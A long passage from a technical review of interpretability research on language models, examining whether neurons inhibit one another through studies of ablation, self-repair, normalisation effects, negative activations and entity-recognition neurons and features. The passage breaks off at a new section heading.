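Redundancy isn't universal. In a community that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The communities Shilov and colleagues found also account for only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, a community of at most 128 neurons could explain the contribution of at least one layer. An AI model classified 19.5% of the communities as suppressing particular output tokens and only 3.7% as involved in retrieval or computation. Shilov and colleagues intervened only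 at the last token of the prompt, so they could not detect interactions at the subject's name, where the standard account places the enrichment step of factual recall.

### Information below zero

Tests of inhibition must define when the inhibited neuron counts as switched off. Researchers often dismiss the small negative activations that GELU and Swish produce.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested that assumption in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. They replaced negative gate values with zero and left positive ones unchanged, but only in "Wasserstein neurons". These are neurons whose pre-activations over a text are distributed very differently from a bell curve, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. They often produce very different values for nearly identical inputs.

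Clamping the top 2% of these neurons in each layer doubled perplexity in Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen. Clamping random neurons had much smaller effects. Clamping 1% of the top neurons also made all three models worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

To test whether this was a side effect of general damage, Kong and colleagues clamped enough of the most ordinary neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount. They had to clamp 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen, but grammatical accuracy stayed largely intact. In Llama, the extra errors from clamping the Wasserstein neurons fell mainly on words and marks that give a sentence its structure, such as determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. The early layers were the most sensitive.

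Kong and colleagues examined one neuron in the smaller model Pythia 1.4B, using the ten pairs of inputs that it separated most strongly relative to how similar the inputs were. In eight of these pairs, both pre-activations were negative, one much more so than the other. If only positive values counted as activity, the neuron would have been recorded as inactive on both inputs.

The same mistake is possible in an inhibition experiment. Suppose B is a gated neuron with a linear value of 5, and A lowers its gate value from −1 to −4. Swish turns these gate values into −0.27 and −0.07, so B's activation changes from about −1.3 to −0.4. A suppresses most of B's output, even though B's gate is already negative without A. Setting every negative gate value to zero before comparing the runs with and without A would hide this change.

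Kong and colleagues show that negative gate values matter, but they don't show what causes them. Ablating earlier neurons one at a time while recording the gate value would show whether any of them push it below zero.

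## Self-repair: why ablation can look like released inhibition

When researchers ablate a component, later components often contribute more to the model's answer and make up for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair. If ablating component A makes a later component B contribute more, it can look like disinhibition, as if A had been inhibiting B, but there are other possible explanations. B may have been erasing part of what A wrote, and now has nothing to erase. Or removing A may have lowered the normalisation scale, which enlarges every remaining contribution.

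### The same repair from opposite causes

Suppose the score of "Seattle" is 12, and neuron A contributes 3 of that. The table shows what happens to the score and to a later neuron, B, when A's activation is set to zero.

| Relation between A and B | B's activation | B's contribution to the score | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B erases part of A's output | 1.4 → 0 | −2.1 → 0 | −0.9 |
| A inhibits B | 0 → 1.4 | 0 → +2.1 | −0.9 |
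| No connection, but the final scale falls from 2.1 to 2 | 1.4 → 1.4 | +2.1 → +2.2 | −2.55 |

The first row follows an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024). A excites B, supplying all of B's pre-activation of 1.4, and B then subtracts 70% of what A added to the score, so A's net effect is 0.9. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so B's contribution rises from −2.1 to 0. Anyone who looks only at the score would count this as 2.1 of repair, but B has become *less* active, which is the opposite of disinhibition.

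In the second row, A contributes −1.4 to B, which cancels B's other inputs. Without A, B becomes active and supports the answer. The score changes by the same amount as in the first row, so only B's activation can distinguish the two cases.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind Chinchilla model. On 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they measured two effects of each attention and MLP layer at the last token. The direct effect is how much the layer's output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer, with the normalisation scale held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the rest of the model. They used 15 replacement prompts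 because single replacements gave noisy results.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone should cause, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, they recalculated every later layer's direct effect after each ablation. In their examples, ablating one attention layer, such as layer 18, made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect. Many late MLPs, which had been lowering the top answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation.

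The response was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. It was most predictable for ablations at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. At that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLPs erasing less, while attention contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can't be the general cause of self-repair that earlier researchers suspected, because DeepMind trained this model without it.

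McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with a toy model whose output is *x* + *f*, where *x* normally equals an input *u*. In the erasure version, *f* is −*x*, so the output is zero with or without *x*. In the repair version, *f* is zero while *x* is intact but becomes *u* when *x* is removed, so the output is always *u*. A single neuron could implement the repair version for positive inputs:

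**f = ReLU(u − x)**

Here *x* inhibits *f*. More generally, a neuron can respond only to the values it receives. If a backup neuron is quiet while A is active and becomes active when A is set to zero, A must have been lowering its activation, directly or through other components. A true backup of this kind therefore involves inhibition, while an erasing neuron doesn't. (The inference is weaker for counterfactual ablation, which might itself excite the backup.)

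The Chinchilla experiment doesn't show which of these mechanisms operates between neurons, because it measured whole layers. Like the experiment on neuron communities, it also covered only the last token of the prompt, not the subject's name.

### Erasure by single neurons and heads

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text, rather than whole layers on factual prompts. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn on a million tokens of the model's training data by replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

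Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, as in other models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components restored more than the ablated head had contributed, and the model did better without it.

To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that MLP repaired the most, the neuron with the largest response usually lowered the correct token's score in the normal run, and lowered it less after the ablation. Pythia's neurons are ungated, so a neuron's direct effect is its activation times a fixed number. For an active neuron, a less negative direct effect means a lower activation, so the head had been exciting these neurons, as in the first row of the table.

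A few neurons can account for much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, the top neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the selected tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be suppression neurons, each of which targets different tokens. They estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly after an ablation, in ways that largely cancel, so the few neurons with large effects are only part of the response.

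Attention heads can also erase earlier layers' predictions. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that does this. When earlier layers predict a word already in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". Ablating the components that predict "love" leaves the head with nothing to suppress.

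McDougall and colleagues tested this on the "Mary and John" sentences from the previous section by ablating the three main heads that copy the right name to the output. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the resulting self-repair. Other heads, which had no large negative effect before the ablation, started to support the right name through a different mechanism. These backup heads are better candidates for disinhibition than the two suppressing heads.

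### Repair through normalisation

Normalisation can produce self-repair even when no later component responds. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, *S′* instead of *S*. Rushing and Nanda show that the correct token's score changes by

**(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect**

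In the third row of the table, the scale falls from 2.1 to 2, so *S/S′* is 1.05. The first term is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and the second is 1.05 × −3 = −3.15, so their sum is −2.55. The score has recovered 0.45, or 15% of A's direct effect, although B's activation hasn't changed.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M provide a clean test because the model's attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after these heads. For one of them, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalisation scale fell in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, in 99% under mean ablation, and in 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation is therefore particularly prone to this error, although it is otherwise the natural way to look for inhibition.

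Rushing and Nanda report that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication. It covers only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because some shares were extreme.

### Opposition before any ablation

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) suggests that much of what looks like repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the outputs that adjacent layers write to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had written. MLPs did most of the cancelling. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, which is another reason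 not to generalise from GPT-2 to newer models.

When Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's output up or down, the next layer's correction grew or shrank almost in proportion. But when they removed the output entirely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the removed output, mostly in early layers. Released erasure should raise the cosine only to about zero. A positive cosine fits a backup better, because something else in the stream must be driving the next layer to write this content. Patrawala and colleagues caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never normally occurs.

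The correction is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which overlap with the enrichment stage of factual recall. The next layer may instead be erasing less if it appears to add more information about an entity after an early MLP is ablated.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested single neurons in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The models judged statements as true or false, and each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the attribute. One or two "core" neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

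Instead of deleting the core neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. A dose of +1 leaves a core neuron's activation unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the partner statement, and 0 gives it the average of the two. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the verdict. If the later neuron were an emergency backup, its contribution should stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

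**contribution = baseline + slope × dose**

Of 81 later neurons and similar units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, called counterweights, and positive for 16. This ratio isn't representative, because the researchers chose units that write words related to truth or falsity. Lines fitted to the contributions at three doses predicted those at two other doses with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

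One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 in the normal run and about +1.1 at a dose of −1, summed over a true statement and its false partner. At a dose of −1, the core neurons push towards the wrong verdict, so a neuron that opposes them supports the right one. The change of sign therefore doesn't show that the counterweight has taken over the core neurons' function.

These results favour the view that the counterweights oppose the core neurons all the time, rather than only after ablation, but they don't settle whether the core neurons inhibit the counterweights. A negative slope arises if a core neuron excites a neuron that writes against the verdict or inhibits one that writes in favour of it. Either can produce a straight-line response. Ahmad and colleagues found that the size of the slope correlates with how closely the core's output weights align with the later unit's input weights,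 but they measured alignment without regard to sign.

They also tested whether normalisation could explain the changes. Rescaling changes a contribution's size but not its sign, so it can't explain the sign reversal in Gemma. In the three models tested, it explained at most 4.5% of the change. This is compatible with the earlier 30%, which is a share of a head's direct effect after its output was replaced. Swapping in the partner's signal need not shrink the residual stream.

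### Telling the explanations apart

Three measurements can separate disinhibition from the other explanations. The table shows what each should find if A acts on B directly.

| Measurement | A inhibits B | B erases A's output | Only normalisation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's pre-activation after ablating A | Rises | Falls | Unchanged, or rescaled |
| B's contribution to the answer after ablating A with normalisation frozen | Rises if B supports the answer | Becomes less negative | Unchanged |
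| B's pre-activation after removing A's output from B's input only | Rises | Falls | Unchanged |

The first measurement matters most, because it distinguishes inhibition from erasure. In a gated model, it requires recording both the gate value and the linear value. For the second measurement, researchers need to freeze both the normalisation before B's layer and the final normalisation, since either can change B's contribution.

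The third measurement, a path cut, removes A's output only from B's input and leaves it in the stream for every other component. It is most informative when compared with full ablation. If B's activation rises after full ablation but not after the path cut, either A suppresses B only indirectly or B is responding to some wider change.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, made this comparison for attention heads in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in sentences like the "Mary and John" ones. After full ablation, backup heads supported the right name more. When Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input, that support hardly changed or fell slightly. The retrieval heads were therefore not inhibiting the backup heads directly, though they may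 have done so indirectly. The copy-suppressing heads did suppress less after the path cut, as expected if they erase what the retrieval heads write.

The same study shows that these mechanisms can combine. After the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost score difference between the two names. Of that 0.97, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, other heads and MLPs 0.51, and normalisation about 0.14.

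Repair also depends on model size. When an ablation removed 0.5 from the score difference, the smallest Pythia model made up for the whole loss, while the largest still lost 0.38. In a similar experiment on the largest model, the remaining heads together restored only 0.07, but the loss grew by 0.30 when Gupta and colleagues stopped 34 backup heads from responding. Other responses may have offset those of the backup heads, so a small overall repair doesn't rule out strong disinhibition of particular components.

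## Experiments on entity recognition

If neurons that recognise entities inhibit one another, silencing one of them should make others more active. To test this, researchers first have to find neurons, or groups of neurons, that respond to known entities. Several studies have done so, but they locate recognition in different layers. Inhibition could explain the difference, though there are simpler explanations.

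### Finding entity cells

In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person or thing. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts in seven language models. They call an MLP neuron an entity cell if it responds to one entity and writes information identifying that entity into the residual stream.

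They chose 200 popular entities, mostly people, places and titles of films or shows, from a question set called PopQA. For each entity they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every neuron at the last token of the name. To put all neurons on the same scale, they subtracted each neuron's average activation over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. The result, *z*, measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. They then ranked the neurons by

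**stability score = (average z)² / (standard deviation of z)**

and took the top neuron as the candidate cell for that entity.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The top neuron for Barack Obama was neuron 10941 in layer 2. It also ranked first for most misspellings and rephrasings of his name, and the top neuron for Paris still ranked first when the name was written in other scripts. This suggests that these neurons respond to more than one exact string.

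### What the score rewards

Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, so the standard deviation is half the difference between the two values. The following neurons are invented.

| Neuron | *z* on first prompt | *z* on second prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 10 | 8 | 81 |
| Moderately active | 4.1 | 3.9 | 160 |
| Less active than usual | −4.1 | −3.9 | 160 |

The very active neuron comes last because its two values differ more. The other two tie because squaring the average removes its sign. A neuron that an entity consistently silences can therefore rank as high as one that the entity activates. An inhibition study should look at just such silenced neurons. In a gated model such as Qwen2.5, though, a negative *z* can also mean that the neuron is strongly active and subtracting its output vector. The published map of cells gives each neuron's layer and number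 but not the sign of its *z*.

The score may also favour early layers. An entity's prompts differ only in the attribute word before the name ("origin" or "role"). That word can influence the name's position through one attention block by layer 0 and through 21 by layer 20. Neurons in later layers should therefore vary more between the two prompts, and the score penalises variation. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same score produced broader and deeper distributions in four models from other families. Still, the 99% figure may partly reflect this bias as well as where recognition happens.

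### What reversing a cell shows

Yona and colleagues used negative ablation to test whether the cells affect factual recall. They multiplied a cell's activation by numbers from 1 down to −3 and measured recall of facts about its entity, on a scale where 1 is the unmodified model. The scale is based on log-probabilities, with unfamiliar names in place of the entity as the baseline. With Obama's cell multiplied by −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, reversing the activation substantially damaged recall of the cell's own entity without destabilising the model.

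This result doesn't show that the cells are necessary for recall, although Yona and colleagues take it as evidence that they are. Negative ablation reverses a cell's signal rather than just removing it. Suppose the residual stream contains 8 units of a direction that identifies Obama, and the Obama cell supplies 3 of them. Setting the cell to zero leaves 5, which may be enough for recall. Multiplying it by −3 turns its 3 units into −9 and leaves −4, so later layers receive evidence *against* Obama. Negative ablation can therefore make a cell look necessary even when it supplies a minority of the signal. The result near a multiplier of 0 is more relevant to necessity. The sweep includes that point, but the figure of 0.123 comes from the most negative end.

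For similar reasons, the result is weak evidence about backup neurons. If Obama's cell normally contributes −1 to a later neuron that could also recognise him, zeroing the cell would raise that neuron's input by 1, which is ordinary disinhibition. A multiplier of −3 would raise it by 4, because the cell would now excite the backup. Recall might still collapse, even with a strong backup, because the cell would also be writing the opposite of "Obama" into the residual stream.

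The Trump control shows that Obama's cell is selective, but it provides little evidence about inhibition. If Obama's cell is inactive on questions about Trump, multiplying its activation by −3 leaves it inactive, so recall about Trump stays near 1 whatever connections exist between the two cells. Testing whether the cells of different entities compete would require recording one entity's cell on a text about the other. In this pair, direct inhibition could run only from Trump's cell, in layer 1, to Obama's, in layer 2. Yona and colleagues report answer probabilities but not the activations of other neurons, so their results can't show whether any cell's activation rises when another's falls.

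The check helps with the sign problem. A neuron that is silent on its entity's name stays silent there under any multiplier, so most such neurons should fail. The 131 neurons that passed are therefore probably active on their entities. The 69 that failed could include some that their entities suppress and others that scored well by luck.

### Cells that entities share

Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the activations come from the last token, so these neurons may be responding partly to that word. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so not every cell responds this way.

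The Troy neuron passed the causal check for Troy but not for Helen of Troy. One explanation is that this neuron detects "Troy" and something else distinguishes the woman from the city. This could be another neuron that recognises Helen, or one that inhibits city-related neurons when "Helen of" comes first. As in the crossed-names example, either circuit would work, and a map of top-ranked neurons can't show which one the model uses.

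### Adding a cell's signal

Yona and colleagues also tried to make the model recall facts about an entity that the prompt doesn't name. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the model's state at X to an average over entities, and then activated one cell there. They counted the attempt as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

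They report results for the 109 questions that the model answered by this standard when it saw the real name:

| What they put at X | Success |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the right cell | 63.3% |

One cell was nearly always enough for the entities that succeeded at all. Of the 79 entities tested, 41 succeeded with one cell and 42 with the top five.

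This is better evidence than the ablations, because a wrong cell at X had no effect. It shows that later layers can use the output of one early neuron to recall facts about an entity. But the amounts were often unnatural. Yona and colleagues multiplied the difference between the cell's usual value on its entity and its average value by up to 200. They picked the best multiplier separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look stronger than it is. At high multipliers, the cell may succeed partly by raising the normalisation scale, which shrinks the contribution of the average entity.

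The injection experiment concerns excitation. Its result would be equally consistent with a model in which entity cells never inhibit anything and one in which the correct cell both activates relevant attributes and suppresses irrelevant ones.

### Weaker results in other models

Fine-tuning the same model to follow instructions hardly changed its cells. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the ablation check. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the top neurons were again mostly in early layers, but the causal effects were weaker and the comparison of Obama with Trump was noisy. Far fewer cells passed outside the Qwen family. The last column gives the number of entities for which injecting up to five cells restored at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beat the controls.

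| Model | Cells passing ablation, of 200 | Of those, passing injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Of the other model families, OLMo has the best injection results, but reversing a cell in OLMo also damaged recall of facts about the control entity. OLMo's cells may be less selective, or other neurons may depend on them.

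Surprisingly, the clearest cells are in a Qwen model, although Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes more to recall than MLPs do in Qwen-based models. Both findings could be right. Reversing a neuron or amplifying it many times over shows what it *can* do to the output, but its normal contribution may be modest. Attention may also be mainly responsible for assembling the name, after which a single neuron can detect the result. In either case, the Qwen result is not enough to assume that a Llama or Mistral model recognises people through single neurons.

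### A recognition neuron in GPT-2

An entity cell indicates which entity a text mentions. A neuron could instead indicate only that the text mentions something familiar. *Localising recognition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small.

The search used five familiar phrases, such as "George Bush" and "real estate", and five unfamiliar ones, such as "Shark car" and "Time swing". Neuron 2946 was the only one in the layer with a positive activation on all the familiar phrases and an activation below 0.05 on all the unfamiliar ones. This alone is weak evidence, because if every neuron had a 50% chance of being active on each phrase, about three of the layer's 3,072 neurons would meet both criteria by chance.

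The neuron is in the first layer's MLP, so no other neuron can inhibit it. Its input comes from the token embedding and the layer's attention heads. Head 7 accounts for most of the difference in the neuron's pre-activation between familiar and unfamiliar phrases, raising it on familiar ones and lowering it on unfamiliar ones.

The proposed mechanism depends on where the head attends. Each earlier token has a value that reaches the neuron in proportion to the attention it receives. Words that often begin a known phrase, such as "George", have positive values, while filler words such as "the" have negative ones. At "Bush", head 7 attends almost entirely to "George". At the end of an unfamiliar phrase, it spreads its attention over about five tokens. With invented values of +3 for the first word of a phrase and −1 for everything else, the head contributes:

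- 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × (−1) = 2.8 on a familiar phrase
- 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2 on an unfamiliar phrase

Here an attention head, rather than another neuron, suppresses the neuron because the head fails to find a match. This doesn't require a neuron that detects unfamiliar phrases. The post points out that in a text containing only words that begin known phrases, the head would contribute a positive amount wherever it attended, and the neuron would activate on nonsense.

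An earlier version of the post, *Enumerating objects a model knows using entity detection*, uses the mechanism to search for phrases the model knows. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion token pairs. Head 7 attends strongly from the second token to the first in about a million of them, and a threshold on the neuron's input narrows these further. The final list includes "Harry Potter", "Wall Street" and "Hong Kong", none of which were in the original ten phrases. This is much better evidence for the mechanism than the search that found the neuron.

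But the list also includes "Marshall Kong" and "Serge Johnson". The author thought that at least half the pairs were real, and that the neuron accepts about five first names for each famous surname. This is probably because head 7 compares tokens through only 64 dimensions, too few to match each surname with only the right first names.

"Marshall Kong" is a real example of the crossed-names problem. A later neuron that detected the mismatch could inhibit whatever "Kong" would otherwise activate, so such phrases would be good prompts for an inhibition experiment. The earlier version doesn't establish whether later layers correct these mistakes. It also describes neuron 2946 as one of several with this function. The neuron misses some known names and seems to respond more to American topics, so ablating it alone might have little effect.

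### Does recognition limit interference?

The post suggests that such a neuron, active only on familiar phrases, could let the model ignore false matches. If phrases are stored in superposition, an unfamiliar phrase will partly resemble many familiar ones. The post reports no experiment that tests this conjecture by removing the neuron and checking whether interference increases in later layers.

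Even if the conjecture is right, the recognition neuron could work by excitation, without inhibiting anything. Suppose a later "politician" neuron has a constant of −1 and receives +1 from the recognition neuron. On "George Bush", the evidence for a politician is 1, so the politician neuron outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. On an unfamiliar phrase, interference supplies false evidence of 0.4 and the recognition neuron outputs 0, so the politician neuron outputs ReLU(0.4 − 1) = 0. The constant suppresses the false evidence, and the recognition neuron cancels the constant when a phrase is familiar. On a different familiar phrase with the same 0.4 of interference, the output would therefore be 0.4, so this arrangement doesn't prevent interference between familiar phrases. For that, a model would need more specific connections, possibly inhibitory ones.

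The analysis of neuron 2946 leaves out the heads that attend to distant tokens because they can't detect a two-word phrase, but those heads still affect the layer's neurons. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) shows that several first-layer heads in GPT-2 small with spread-out attention together provide a roughly linear summary of the surrounding text. Gibson used the weights and one sample text to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to this context. A test of whether a recognition neuron inhibits later ones should therefore place the same phrases in several texts, because the topic may raise or lower a neuron's activation independently of the phrase.

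### Features for known and unknown entities

Work on larger models has mostly used learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a feature with its own activation. A feature can draw on many neurons, each of which can contribute to many features.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. To find features for known entities, they scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They reversed the subtraction to find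 features for unknown entities.

Some features had high scores for all four types of entity. One is active on known entities such as "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on invented ones such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". The second feature means that the model represents unfamiliarity with a separate signal, as well as by the absence of recognition.

Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost every question about unknown entities, and could make it refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the feature's direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream greatly reduced refusals, while increasing the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly.

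The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. If it was perpendicular to the stream, normalisation would have shrunk everything else at that position to about 45% of its usual size, which is a large untargeted suppression. Ferrando and colleagues compared the effect with that of ten random features at the same strength, which is the right control for this problem.

They also found a more specific kind of suppression, which acts on certain attention heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. These heads copy an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a known entity's name made the heads attend to that entity less, and adding the known-entity feature made them attend to it more. So unfamiliarity can block recall by reducing later heads' attention to any attributes the early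 layers have added. The effect resembles that of the GPT-2 neurons that switch off an attention head, and neither involves directly lowering another neuron's activation.

Ferrando and colleagues didn't test whether the known-entity feature inhibits the unknown-entity feature. The two are rarely active together, but this would be true even without any connection between them, because the researchers selected them for responding to opposite sets of entities.

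### Inhibiting the default "can't answer" response

The best evidence that entity recognition has an inhibitory effect comes from experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers trained a network to approximate the model's MLPs with learned features, and traced how the features affected each other on particular prompts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find a record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active on nearly any question to the assistant activate this group, so declining to answer appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. With these weakened or inactive,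 Claude answers "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the activations:

- When they activated the known-answer features on the question about Batkin, the "can't answer" features became weaker and Claude named an apparently random sport.
- When they suppressed the known-answer features on the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes responded with words that express uncertainty.
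- When they activated the unknown-name features on the question about Jordan, Claude still didn't refuse.

Another case comes closest to the direct test for inhibition. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a well-known one that he didn't write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, perhaps because the model recognised his name without knowing his papers. Strongly suppressing those features made the "can't answer" and unknown-name features more active, and eventually made Claude refuse. Disinhibition predicts this effect, which was observed in the features as well as in the output.

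There are two reasons for caution. The interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, which the researchers take as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Any suppression that pushed activations below zero would also have the problems of negative ablation.

The other reason is that an inhibitory connection between features isn't necessarily one between neurons. Suppose a known-entity feature consists of two neurons that contribute −3 and +1 to a neuron behind the "can't answer" response. The feature inhibits that neuron by 2, although one of its two neurons excites it. The result shows that recognition can inhibit another learned representation, but it doesn't identify a neuron that does the inhibiting. Here, recognition inhibits a tendency to decline to answer, not the recall of a competing fact.

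### A partial replication in Gemma

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes an attempt to find a similar circuit in an open model. The experiments used the base version of Gemma, which doesn't tend to refuse, so they could test whether features active on "Michael Jordan" matter for the answer, but couldn't test the inhibition of a "can't answer" response.

The prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" activated 4,697 features that the same prompt with "Michael Batkin" did not. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. At five times their normal strength, the probability was only 1.6% and the output became incoherent. The added features presumably include some about basketball, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recognition.

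The ablations gave negative results. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, and removing as many random features lowered it by 29. The post also reports 106 features that were active on three known people and on none of the invented ones. Removing those caused a drop of 1.8%, compared with 7.0% for 535 random features. The drop per feature is about the same in both cases, so these 106 didn't have an unusually large effect either.

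In the post, the Batkin prompt had 9.7 million inhibitory connections between active features and the Jordan prompt had 6.8 million, a ratio of 1.43. The Batkin prompt also had more active features, 7,035 compared with 5,804. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, which by itself would give a ratio of 1.47. The difference in connections therefore needs no special explanation, and the author doesn't claim a causal one.

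### Why the studies find different layers

| Source | Model | What it locates | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Localising recognition* | GPT-2 small | Neuron for familiar two-token phrases | First of 12 |
| Yona and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Neurons for particular entities | 0–5 of 28 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Features for any known or unknown entity | Scores peak around 9 of 26 |
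| *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* | Gemma 2 2B | Features shared by three known people | Mostly 4–10 of 26 |

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how well the internal representations of five models group together different mentions of the same entity and keep different entities apart. Scores comparable to precision and recall ranged from 0.66 to 0.9, and information about entities occupied a small number of dimensions in early layers.

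Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate identifying an entity from judging whether it is familiar. A model could identify Obama and Paris with separate early neurons, then combine many such signals into a general "known entity" feature, which would have to come in a later layer. Ferrando and colleagues describe a similar progression, from specialised and less reliable features in early layers to general ones in the middle layers. Excitation alone would be enough to build such a feature. The studies also used different models, and nobody has applied both methods to the same one.

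The measurements also differ. Yona and colleagues recorded neurons, which show what each layer computes. Ferrando and colleagues read features from the residual stream, which carries forward what earlier layers have written. Their scores level off after layer 9 instead of falling, but this may be because the stream still carries the earlier information, so it doesn't show that later neurons keep recognising the entity.

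Early cells could still be inhibiting later neurons, which could explain why so few top-ranked cells lie beyond layer 5 in Qwen2.5-7B. To test this, researchers could set Obama's cell to zero and search layers 3 to 27 again for neurons that respond to his name. Any neurons that became active may have been disinhibited, which researchers could check by cutting the path from Obama's cell to those neurons and by comparing the cell with random neurons from layer 2.

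## Experiments on factual recall across layers

In the standard account of factual recall, early MLPs add attributes such as "basketball" at the last token of an athlete's name. Researchers have studied this step by ablating neurons, layers and the paths between them. Several experiments show that one component depends on another. Some also show suppression, but usually of a possible answer rather than a neuron.

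### From an athlete's name to a sport

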